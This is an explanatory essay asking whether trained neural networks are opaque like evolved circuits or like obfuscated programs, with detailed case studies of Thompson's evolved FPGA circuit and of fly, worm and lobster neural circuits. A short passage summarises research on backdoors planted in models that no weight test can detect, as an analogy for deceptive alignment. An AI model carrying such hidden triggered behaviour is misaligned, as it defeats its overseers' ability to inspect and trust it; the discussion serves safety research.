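# Are trained neural networks opaque like evolved circuits or like obfuscated programs?

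## Three ways a working system can be hard to understand

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights, that no person chose. Anyone with the file can read every weight, rerun any computation and change any weight to see what happens. Yet researchers usually cannot explain how the weights produce a given answer. This is an example of opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a system produces its behaviour even with full access to its parts.

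Trained networks can be compared with two older kinds of opaque system. Organisms are hard to explain because evolution does not select for being easy to understand, while obfuscated programs are hard to explain because someone rewrote them to hide how they work. Patient study should explain trained networks piece by piece if they resemble organisms, but it may never reach the part that matters if they resemble obfuscated programs.

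### How training finds the weights

The basic unit of a network, an artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others alone, so that a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ puts out

max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is one more adjustable number. Each layer of neurons feeds the next. A network that sorts photographs starts from the brightness of pixels and ends with a score for each label; a language model starts from a stretch of text and ends with a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

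The weights begin as random numbers, and gradient descent improves them. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error L, and works out for every weight how L would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η setting the size of the step. One backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all the weights, so millions or billions of them move together, each in its own direction. The program repeats this over and over.

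A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, keeps the better ones, and makes the next generation by randomly altering them or combining pairs of them. It has no gradient to indicate which changes will help. Because it needs only a score, it also works on things that have no formula to differentiate, such as the physical chip that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s to tell two tones apart.

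Both searches reward performance. Unless someone adds a term for it, neither gives any credit for an arrangement that an engineer could follow.

### What an explanation would contain

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the aim as translation into algorithms that people can understand. It also repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which a machine has turned from readable source code into bare instructions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard, by which someone understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical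 goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

By that standard, reading a network's weights provides little understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know practically everything about a network's implementation but don't know its algorithm.

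Researchers must break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. Neurons are the obvious parts, but as Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, either in one neuron or in a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling a part and seeing what changes, which is called ablation, or a lesion in neuroscience.

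*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", pushed it towards "Austin". A parallel shortcut skipped the Texas step. The researchers suppressed the Dallas features by pushing them past zero to negative values, which is harsher than plain ablation. In response, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

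That explanation is real, but it covers something small. It also came from a favourable sample, because the group got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ablation can also mislead. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra points out that switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French merely because that neuron interacts strongly with everything else. A part can also look essential when it is useless. Some image classifiers have neurons that fire strongly only for one class of picture, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers intervened in training to stop such neurons from forming.

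### Difficulties that resemble opacity

Some networks go unexplained because people lack access to them. Companies keep the internals of many models private, and Saphra says that even those that grant some access rarely share the intermediate versions from training. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes such restrictions from opacity that comes from the model itself. It also cites the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, how code realises it, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and input data. A developer with every file can know the code and the run in full and still not know how the trained network functions as a whole.

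Size is harder to set aside, because a system can be too large for anyone to read in full. A flowchart with a million yes-or-no questions would exhaust any reader, who could still follow one path through it and explain each question along the way. A network's steps are just as easy to follow, since they are multiplications and additions, but they have no labels to explain what they represent. Even very small networks can be hard to understand. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the largest network that the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and they have not yet managed to do the same for one with 432.

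A system can also seem hard to understand because researchers are using the wrong method. A network may have a good explanation in terms of features, while a study of its single neurons finds no clear pattern. The result would look the same if the network were opaque. One way to check a method is to try it on a machine that engineers already understand. If it fails there too, its failure on a network is weak evidence that the network is opaque.

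### Kludges, obfuscated programs and trained networks

The remaining systems can still differ in origin. A kludge is a working system built up from whatever was at hand, with no plan that keeps its parts separate or legible. An obfuscated program is one that someone deliberately rewrote so that it behaves as before but its code reveals as little as possible.

| | What did the selecting? | Did anyone hide anything? | Is there a short explanation, and can people find it? |
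|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Evolution or a similar search, by performance | No | Perhaps only a long one, which experiments can recover in pieces |
| Obfuscated program | A person with something to protect | Yes | Often yes, in the original program, but finding it may be infeasible |
| Trained network | Gradient descent, by performance | Not in ordinary training | Open |

The trained network matches the kludge in the first two columns, and for many researchers that settles the matter. Lindsey and colleagues draw the parallel directly, noting that simple training algorithms produce complicated models just as the straightforward basic principles of evolution produce intricate mechanisms. The disagreement is about the last column, which can't be filled in from origin alone, because a process not designed to hide anything might still produce something that no feasible analysis can unravel.

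*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes the best-known argument about that column. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights. A simple learning rule can therefore produce a complicated network, and they conjecture that the same holds for brains.

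Their reason is compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, where good play seems to need a great many rules and any small set of them would leave out much of the skill. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from anything else, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network that recognises objects has to store such facts. In the experiments they cite, networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were not readable.

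They also consider the hope of finding a middle-level description, like the one physics has for gases, where temperature and pressure summarize the motion of countless atoms. This works for a gas because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting their behavior. Brain cells may each be unique and shaped by events as far back as the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either.

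The argument gives good reason to think that a complete description of a capable network will be long, but weaker reason to think that it will be illegible. A telephone directory barely compresses, yet nobody finds it opaque, because its organisation is plain and readers can look up any entry. The Dallas circuit is a little like one entry. Conversely, a short description may explain nothing, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note of a compressed zip file. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for networks. They propose a demanding test for such a language, which is that people could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training it.

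Nobody knows whether such a language exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, and its strong form is that they can understand all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, but they think interpretability cannot succeed if even the weak form is false, because a network might then rely on concepts that nobody can translate into human terms.

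A simple learning rule can also make training seem easier to understand than it is. Like Lillicrap and Kording, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) contrasts a transparent training procedure with an opaque trained model. But someone can know the rule for each step without knowing why a long run of steps ended where it did. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the learning process itself as opaque. Saphra's experience supports this view, since small accidents early in training can send a model in a direction from which it never recovers.

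The fact that a simple training rule can produce an unreadable network also doesn't favour either comparison. Evolution fits the same description, and obfuscation roughly does too, because the scrambling procedure can be public and its output still unreadable.

Gradient training may also produce its own kind of opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of "representational opacity". A deep network's representations are implicit, so a reader needs some inference or transformation to tell what they refer to, and often nobody knows which one. They are also distributed over many units. Gradient descent gives some reason to expect this, since it adjusts all the weights at once and doesn't need to build components one at a time. On this view, a network is hard to understand because its content is in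 a format that people have not learned to read, not because someone hid the content or because the network is a tangle of improvised parts.

### What each comparison predicts

If networks are kludges, partial explanations should accumulate, because experimenters can provoke and measure the effects of a part and use what they learn in later experiments. Solutions should be idiosyncratic, since they depend on what happened to be available during the search, and two networks trained for the same task might have different internal arrangements. Explanations should fail where parts are densely coupled or interact in unexpected ways. A search that rewards only performance will use any interaction that helps, including those a designer would have prevented.

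If a system is obfuscated, by contrast, partial progress in analysing it should reveal nothing about its hidden behaviour, because a good scrambling method defeats every feasible analysis. The system should also look ordinary. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a proven case, in which an attacker plants a backdoor that makes a model behave differently on special inputs and normally on the rest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test on the weights can tell the altered model from a clean one. The attacker's secret key would help, and ARC suggests that a record of the training would help with ordinarily trained networks.

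If networks are opaque in a way peculiar to gradient training, failures to interpret them should cluster where researchers have picked the wrong units. A better way of finding features should then fix many of these failures at once, across models. Similar features and circuits should also recur in networks that different people trained separately, which *Unboxing the Black Box* calls the universality hypothesis. There is less reason to expect this recurrence if networks are kludges.

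Training records are harder to use as evidence, since all three views allow them some value. Saphra argues for them on evolutionary grounds, because a structure may be vestigial, left over from early training, and only its history would show that. In one kind of language model, she and her colleagues saw an internal structure form just before the model improved sharply at some difficult points of grammar. This timing ties the structure to the skill more firmly than an ablation after training could. Such a record is one aid among several for understanding a kludge, but for an obfuscated program, the hidden behaviour must be visible with the key or the record and invisible without it.

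The predictions can also all hold in the same network, in different parts of it. ARC worries about a model that behaves well on nearly every input and badly on a few. Researchers might explain its ordinary behaviour circuit by circuit, as the kludge comparison leads one to expect, and be no closer to finding the bad behaviour.

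## Thompson's evolved tone discriminator and the attempt to explain it

Adrian Thompson evolved his tone-detecting circuit at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. Writers often cite it as a working machine that nobody can explain. The circuit is a good test of the kludge comparison because the search rewarded only performance, and because Thompson and a colleague later tried hard to find out how the result worked. They explained part of it, but the rest depended on the physics of the chip, which matters when comparing the circuit with a trained network.

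### How the circuit evolved

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing bits to the chip's memory. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, compute a simple logical function such as AND or OR, and send each neighbour either the result or a signal passing through. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a whole circuit took 1,800.

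In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), the task was to tell apart 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a change within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to measure times vastly longer than the delays of its parts. Many people thought that 100 cells could not do this.

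The genetic algorithm started from 50 random strings of bits. For each one, a computer loaded the circuit onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the output voltage added up over each burst, iₜ. The score was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |,

which grows as the average outputs for the two tones move apart. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. The gradual scale mattered. In earlier experiments he had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those runs failed because small improvements earned nothing.

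To make each new generation, the program kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49, favouring higher-ranked strings as parents. It often combined two parents, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was more or less copying its input. At generation 650, it mostly held a steady output for the low tone, and by generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson said would look absurd to a digital designer. At generation 3,500, the behaviour looked perfect on the oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 and took the best circuit. The run took two to three weeks, mostly because each test lasted five seconds.

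The strange waveforms arose because the search could use anything the chip's transistors did when wired together. Manufacturers intend the cells to act as logic gates, which are either on or off, but each gate is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Designers follow rules that keep the gates in their on and off states, but the search had no such rules.

### What the circuit depended on

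Thompson first looked for the cells that affected the circuit's performance. He ruled out about half of the circuit by following the wires back from the output. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and kept the clamp only if the score did not fall. This is a form of ablation. In one corner of the array, clamping any single cell made too little difference for the program to detect, but clamping all the cells there caused a noticeable loss. Thompson therefore had to finish the search by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for occasional spikes.

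Thompson found only 32 cells that he could not clamp without affecting the circuit's performance. Some of them had no wired path to the output. Clamping those in the top left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay. Clamping one cell in the bottom right severely damaged performance, even though no other cell received the result it computed, but two live connections did pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

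The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C. At 31°C, the output was steady at 5 volts for all tested frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around both tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The circuit still responded to frequency, but the boundary moved, and the output for one of the two tones began to flicker.

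Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original best circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. It had evolved to suit a particular piece of silicon, but needed only modest further evolution to adapt to a new one.

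### Finding the mechanism

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit. An evolved system may not divide into parts that each have their own job, so they did not assume that this one did. They asked narrower questions and used whatever methods might answer them.

They began by treating the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, so that they could draw a logic diagram. It showed three parts, A, B and C, full of feedback loops that break the rules of digital design. The diagram could not fully explain the circuit, but it did show what happens while the circuit's input is high. In some gates, one input can determine the output alone. An OR gate with one input at 1, for example, outputs 1 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input is high, a chain of such gates cuts every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds both parts settle into fixed states,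 where they stay until the input falls. Meanwhile, part C, which supplies the output, holds its value by feeding it back to itself.

Thompson and Layzell next tested the circuit with single pulses, which had not been used during evolution. The output correctly went high after one short pulse and low after one long pulse. The change always came when the input fell, and the output settled within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit was therefore measuring only the length of the high half of each wave.

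This was hard to reconcile with the logic diagram. The high half of each cycle lasts 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. According to the diagram, all three parts should be static for nearly all of that time, so nothing would be running that could time it. Yet the circuit's behaviour just after each pulse depended on the pulse's length.

Thompson and Layzell suspected that they had missed some activity, so they looked for it in several ways:

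- They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change. It fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. Sometimes this altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. None showed activity during a pulse.
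- They built a detector out of two spare cells to catch spikes too brief to see from outside, and it caught none in any loop.

They also tried to reproduce the circuit in a computer simulation and with separate small chips that had similar delays. Neither copy told the tones apart, even when they varied the simulation's delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. Both copies behaved like the original during the quiet period, so the logic diagram seemed to be correct but incomplete. Whatever stored the length of the pulse was a property of the original chip that neither copy had.

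Thompson and Layzell also examined the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, even though the two had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details that should not have affected their behavior, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. Because the feedback loops were the same in both, this was further evidence against a hidden signal circulating in them.

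The same kind of oscillation appeared inside part A of the final circuit. When the input falls, the loops in A can run again, and how they start depends on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds to produce a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation. It works only if the signals from A reach B and C with the right delays, which also explains why the unconnected cells affect the circuit. These cells lie on or beside the signals' paths. Changing the delays in the simulation caused faults like those seen when the cells were clamped on the chip.

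They never found out what makes part A start differently after a long pulse. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high, but could not confirm it. They ruled out most other possibilities, including hidden circuit activity and slow changes from the chip heating itself.

The results fit the kludge comparison closely. Thompson and Layzell built up partial explanations, using what they learned from one method to help them apply the next. They got stuck at an interaction that no designer would have planned. The ancestor was useful because it showed the key behaviour before later evolution had refined it, which also supports Saphra's case for studying how language models change during training.

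### Whether the circuit might fail later

One of their main questions was whether an engineer could rely on the circuit for years. Even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly start behaving differently without any external cause. Evolution would not have removed such a fault, because each test lasted only five seconds.

Although the timing mechanism remained unknown, the logic diagram showed that the gates return to the same fixed states every time the input goes high. Odd patterns of activity therefore cannot build up in the loops over thousands of cycles, and Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term faults of this kind were highly unlikely.

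That is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows. The reset cannot erase everything, because something physical survives it and carries information about the length of the pulse. The argument also does not cover ageing or changes in temperature. Still, it covers far more cases than anyone had tested, and it rests on one well-understood fact about the circuit rather than a complete account. Researchers might be able to answer some safety questions about trained networks in the same way, if they can find a fact about a network that constrains its behaviour on every input.

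### Retellings and later experiments

Most popular accounts leave out the 1999 analysis. Corliss (1998), summarising a 1997 article in *Science*, reported that Thompson had no idea how the device worked, which was fair at the time. But Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) still said that "no one had the foggiest notion how it worked". It also wrongly said that disabling any one of the unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. Disabling some of them had only a slight effect.

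*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, repeats two other simplifications. It says that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature, but the circuit worked perfectly over a ten-degree range and degraded gradually outside it. It also attributes the effect of the unconnected cells to electromagnetic coupling, one of Thompson's two early suggestions. Coupling may well be how a cell changes the delay on a nearby wire, but by then the analysis had established that the delays were what mattered.

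Few people could check any of this on a real chip. Xilinx, the manufacturer, stopped making the chip soon after Thompson's experiments. The format of its configuration bits had been public, but later manufacturers kept theirs secret. Work of this kind largely stopped until hobbyists and researchers decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve an oscillator without a clock. When they loaded the same circuit onto three other chips of the same model, it produced nothing on two and ran at a very different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to about 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and it recovered when the chip cooled. The frequency of a simple oscillator they had designed by hand varied by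 only about 6% across four chips, so the evolved circuit depended far more on the chip it ran on.

Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator when they published. The next year, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported one on an iCE40, evolved with a system that could reconfigure the chip over 130 times faster than earlier approaches. Thompson's basic result can therefore be reproduced on a chip other than the discontinued one he used. A working discriminator on a chip anyone can buy also makes it easier to investigate whether the timing always comes from the same physical effect.

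### Whether a trained network has a hidden channel

Like Thompson's chip, another evolved circuit used physics that its makers had overlooked. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator. The search instead produced a circuit that worked as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the oscilloscope.

The unexplained part of Thompson and Layzell's circuit was a voltage or charge that the logic diagram left out. A trained network cannot depend on an omitted physical quantity in the same way, because its output follows from its weights, its input and published rules of arithmetic. Researchers can also record every intermediate value without disturbing the computation and run an exact copy on another machine of the same kind, neither of which Thompson and Layzell could do with their circuit.

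Software can still contain surprises, because a search may exploit rules that its designers forgot about. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an evolved program that sorted signals correctly with what seemed to be too few rules. The experimenters tested every possible case and found no errors. They eventually read the code that ran the rules and discovered that the program relied on the order in which the rules were evaluated. As in Thompson's circuit, part of the work happened outside the apparent design, but here the experimenters could find that part by reading, because it was written in the code.

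Neural networks have a similar overlooked resource in the way computers round numbers. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an attempt to use it. Most networks need a nonlinear step between layers, such as the one that turns negative sums into zero. Without it, each layer only multiplies and adds, and a stack of such layers is mathematically no more capable than a single layer:

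W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

That equation assumes exact arithmetic. In a common 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number, m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces any smaller result with zero. Suppose a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m. Adding a and b first gives 0.9m, which the software replaces with zero, so (a + b) × c is also zero. Multiplying each by c first gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Arithmetic that is supposed to be linear is therefore nonlinear very close to zero.

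OpenAI tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. A linear network trained by gradient descent, the usual method, classified 92% of new images correctly. The researchers then scaled the same network's internal values down to the range where rounding matters, and trained it with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score better. Accuracy rose to 96.7%. A researcher who analysed that network with ordinary algebra would wrongly conclude that it was equivalent to a single layer.

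This is a real but narrow exception to the idea that networks have no hidden channel. The researchers had to deliberately push the values into an extreme range, and standard gradient descent would have struggled to find the effect because the software that calculates gradients ignores this kind of rounding. Most importantly, the effect is fully specified. Anyone who suspects it can rerun the network with more precise arithmetic and see whether the behaviour changes, whereas Thompson and Layzell had no way to switch off the physics of their chip.

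*Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) describes a project that trained a network whose only nonlinearity came from rounding. The post also notes that (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so adding the same numbers in a different order may change the result. This is one reason that repeated runs of a model do not always match. Exact reproduction therefore requires the same order of operations as well as the same weights.

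Networks are still hard to explain, as ARC's experience with its 432-weight network shows. Thompson's circuit suggests that tangled feedback alone doesn't make a circuit impossible to explain, since the tangled logic was the part that he and Layzell explained. But that circuit had only 32 working cells and performed one simple task.

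## What has been reverse-engineered in nervous systems

Nervous systems also evolved, but they are harder to explain than Thompson's circuit because even small ones do many things at once. Biologists have worked out what two fruit fly circuits compute and which cells carry out each computation. They have had less success with some systems that look simpler, including a worm's 302 neurons and the small group of neurons that drives a rhythm in a lobster's stomach.

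### The fly's compass

A walking fly keeps track of its heading even in the dark. Theorists proposed a mechanism for this, called a ring attractor, decades before anyone found it in an insect. They were partly trying to explain cells in rodents that fire when the animal faces a particular direction. In a ring attractor, neurons are arranged in a ring, each with its own preferred heading. Each neuron excites those with similar preferences and inhibits those with different ones. If both effects are strong enough, activity gathers into a single bump that sustains itself, and the bump's position on the ring represents the heading.

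In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) describe the input hⱼ to a neuron with preferred heading θⱼ by

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] φ(hₖ) + c.

N is the number of neurons, τ sets how quickly they respond, φ turns negative values into zero, and c is a constant input to every neuron. J_I is negative and provides the broad inhibition. The cosine term adds excitation between neurons with similar headings. The variable v is the animal's turning speed. When the animal stands still, v is zero and the bump stays where it is. When the animal turns, the sine term strengthens one side of the bump and weakens the other, so the bump moves around the ring.

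In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped region of the fly's brain. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) list the ways it matched the theory. The bump followed a visual cue and persisted when the cue disappeared. Given two cues, it settled on one and occasionally switched. When a cue moved, the bump slid or jumped after it.

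Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, used the shapes of two types of neuron to propose how turning moves the bump. Each compass neuron carries signals from one wedge of the ellipsoid body to a second region, the protocerebral bridge, where the single bump becomes two, one on each side. Shift neurons then carry the signals back to the ellipsoid body, but those from the left half of the bridge deliver them slightly clockwise of where they started, and those from the right half slightly counterclockwise. If a left turn makes the left-hand shift neurons more active, they will excite the compass neurons just clockwise of the bump, and the bump will move that way.

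Turner-Evans and colleagues could test this step by step. In ten flies, the difference in activity between the left and right shift neurons correlated with the fly's turning, at 0.65 on average. Electrode recordings showed that single shift neurons fired more during turns towards their own side. Blocking the shift neurons' output changed the activity of the compass neurons. The evidence supported most of the researchers' assumptions, though they had to add some inhibition to their final model that the first sketch had left out.

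*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* later set out these loops cell by cell in a wiring diagram. Starting from that diagram would have been hard. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* shows that a table of the connections between compass and shift neurons, even sorted by cell type, has no visible ring pattern until the neurons are put in order of preferred heading. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) did recover each neuron's place on the ring from its connections alone, but they already knew to look for a ring.

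The theory also assumed many neurons, but the fly has few. In a small ring, the bump should drift towards a few favoured positions, yet Noorman and colleagues saw no sign of this in flies walking in the dark. They then proved that a small ring can hold any heading if the strength of its excitation, J_E, takes one of a few exact values. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such values, and the bump drifts at values in between, so the ring is very sensitive to its tuning.

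### How flies detect motion

A photoreceptor registers changes in light but cannot distinguish left from right. To detect direction, some later cell has to compare at least two neighbouring points. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out a scheme for this from the way walking beetles steered in response to moving patterns, as *From Photons to Behaviors* recounts. Their detector delays the signal from one point, A, and multiplies it by the undelayed signal from its neighbour, B:

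output = A(t − τ) × B(t).

Say a spot takes 50 milliseconds to travel from A to B, and the delay τ is also 50 milliseconds. If the spot moves from A to B, the two signals arrive together and their product is large. If it moves from B to A, the signal from A arrives 100 milliseconds after the signal from B, and the product is close to zero.

Horace Barlow and William Levick suggested a different scheme for the rabbit's retina. Their detector divides by a delayed signal from the other side, which cancels the response to motion in the wrong direction. Both detectors prefer the same direction, so an animal's response to smooth motion doesn't show which one it has.

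*How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* describes a test that can distinguish multiplying motion detectors from dividing ones. The experimenter shows an object at one point and then at the next, with no smooth movement between them. A multiplying detector responds more strongly to the object's second appearance than it would to that appearance alone if the step is in its preferred direction, while a dividing detector responds more weakly if the step is in the opposite direction.

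T4 and T5 cells are the first in the fly's visual pathway to respond to the direction of motion. According to *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, in T4 cells, which detect moving bright edges, signals from Mi9 cells interact by multiplication with signals from Mi1 and Tm3 cells, and signals from C3 and Mi4 cells divide the result. Each term in a scheme first developed from studies of beetles therefore has an identified cell type and chemical transmitter.

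A wiring diagram helped identify the candidates, but *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection*, which mapped this pathway, still described the exact mechanism as imperfectly understood. In both the compass and the motion detector, researchers had a precise hypothesis about the computation before they had the wiring, so they knew which cells to look for and which experiment would prove them wrong.

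### The worm whose wiring has been known since 1986

Since 1986, researchers have had the wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. They have used it to explain particular circuits for sensing and movement. But a 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, concluded that researchers cannot predict from the connections how the system as a whole produces behaviour.

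In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how far the worm's wiring falls short of explaining how signals travel between neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms, while recording calcium levels, a sign of activity, across the rest of the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), activating one neuron reliably produced a response in the other.

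Directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other, but in a large fraction of directly connected pairs, the second neuron consistently did not respond. The researchers also simulated the whole network from the wiring diagram to account for signals that travel indirectly. The simulation predicted response strengths less accurately than using the same average value for every pair would have. Agreement remained poor even when they adjusted the strength and sign of every known connection to fit the measurements.

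Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse, and a wiring diagram does not show this signalling. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded to it. In worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release, several of those responses shrank or vanished. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that seemed to communicate only this way. Signals between them travelled about as fast as signals between other pairs.

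The worms were immobilised, and the genes that made the experiment possible had left them sluggish. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. These problems don't account for RID's influence, which appears without any simulation.

Thompson and Layzell had a similar problem with their chip, whose logic diagram was correct but left out whatever stored the length of the pulse. In the worm, though, the researchers found a channel missing from the wiring diagram and could measure its effects. Their table of responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons that command forward and backward movement and uses the same table as a check. Researchers are still explaining more of the worm, and much of the long delay came from not knowing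 all the parts involved.

### One rhythm from many circuits

The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters contains few neurons, and its wiring is known. It produces an easily recognised output called the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two. As the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP recovers and fires, followed by the PY neurons.

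Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the parts have to be set for this to work. They simulated a simplified circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have five or six strengths, from absent to overwhelming, and they used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. They ran all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

Of these, 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits that fell within the normal range on all 15. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original set.

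The surviving circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the whole range.

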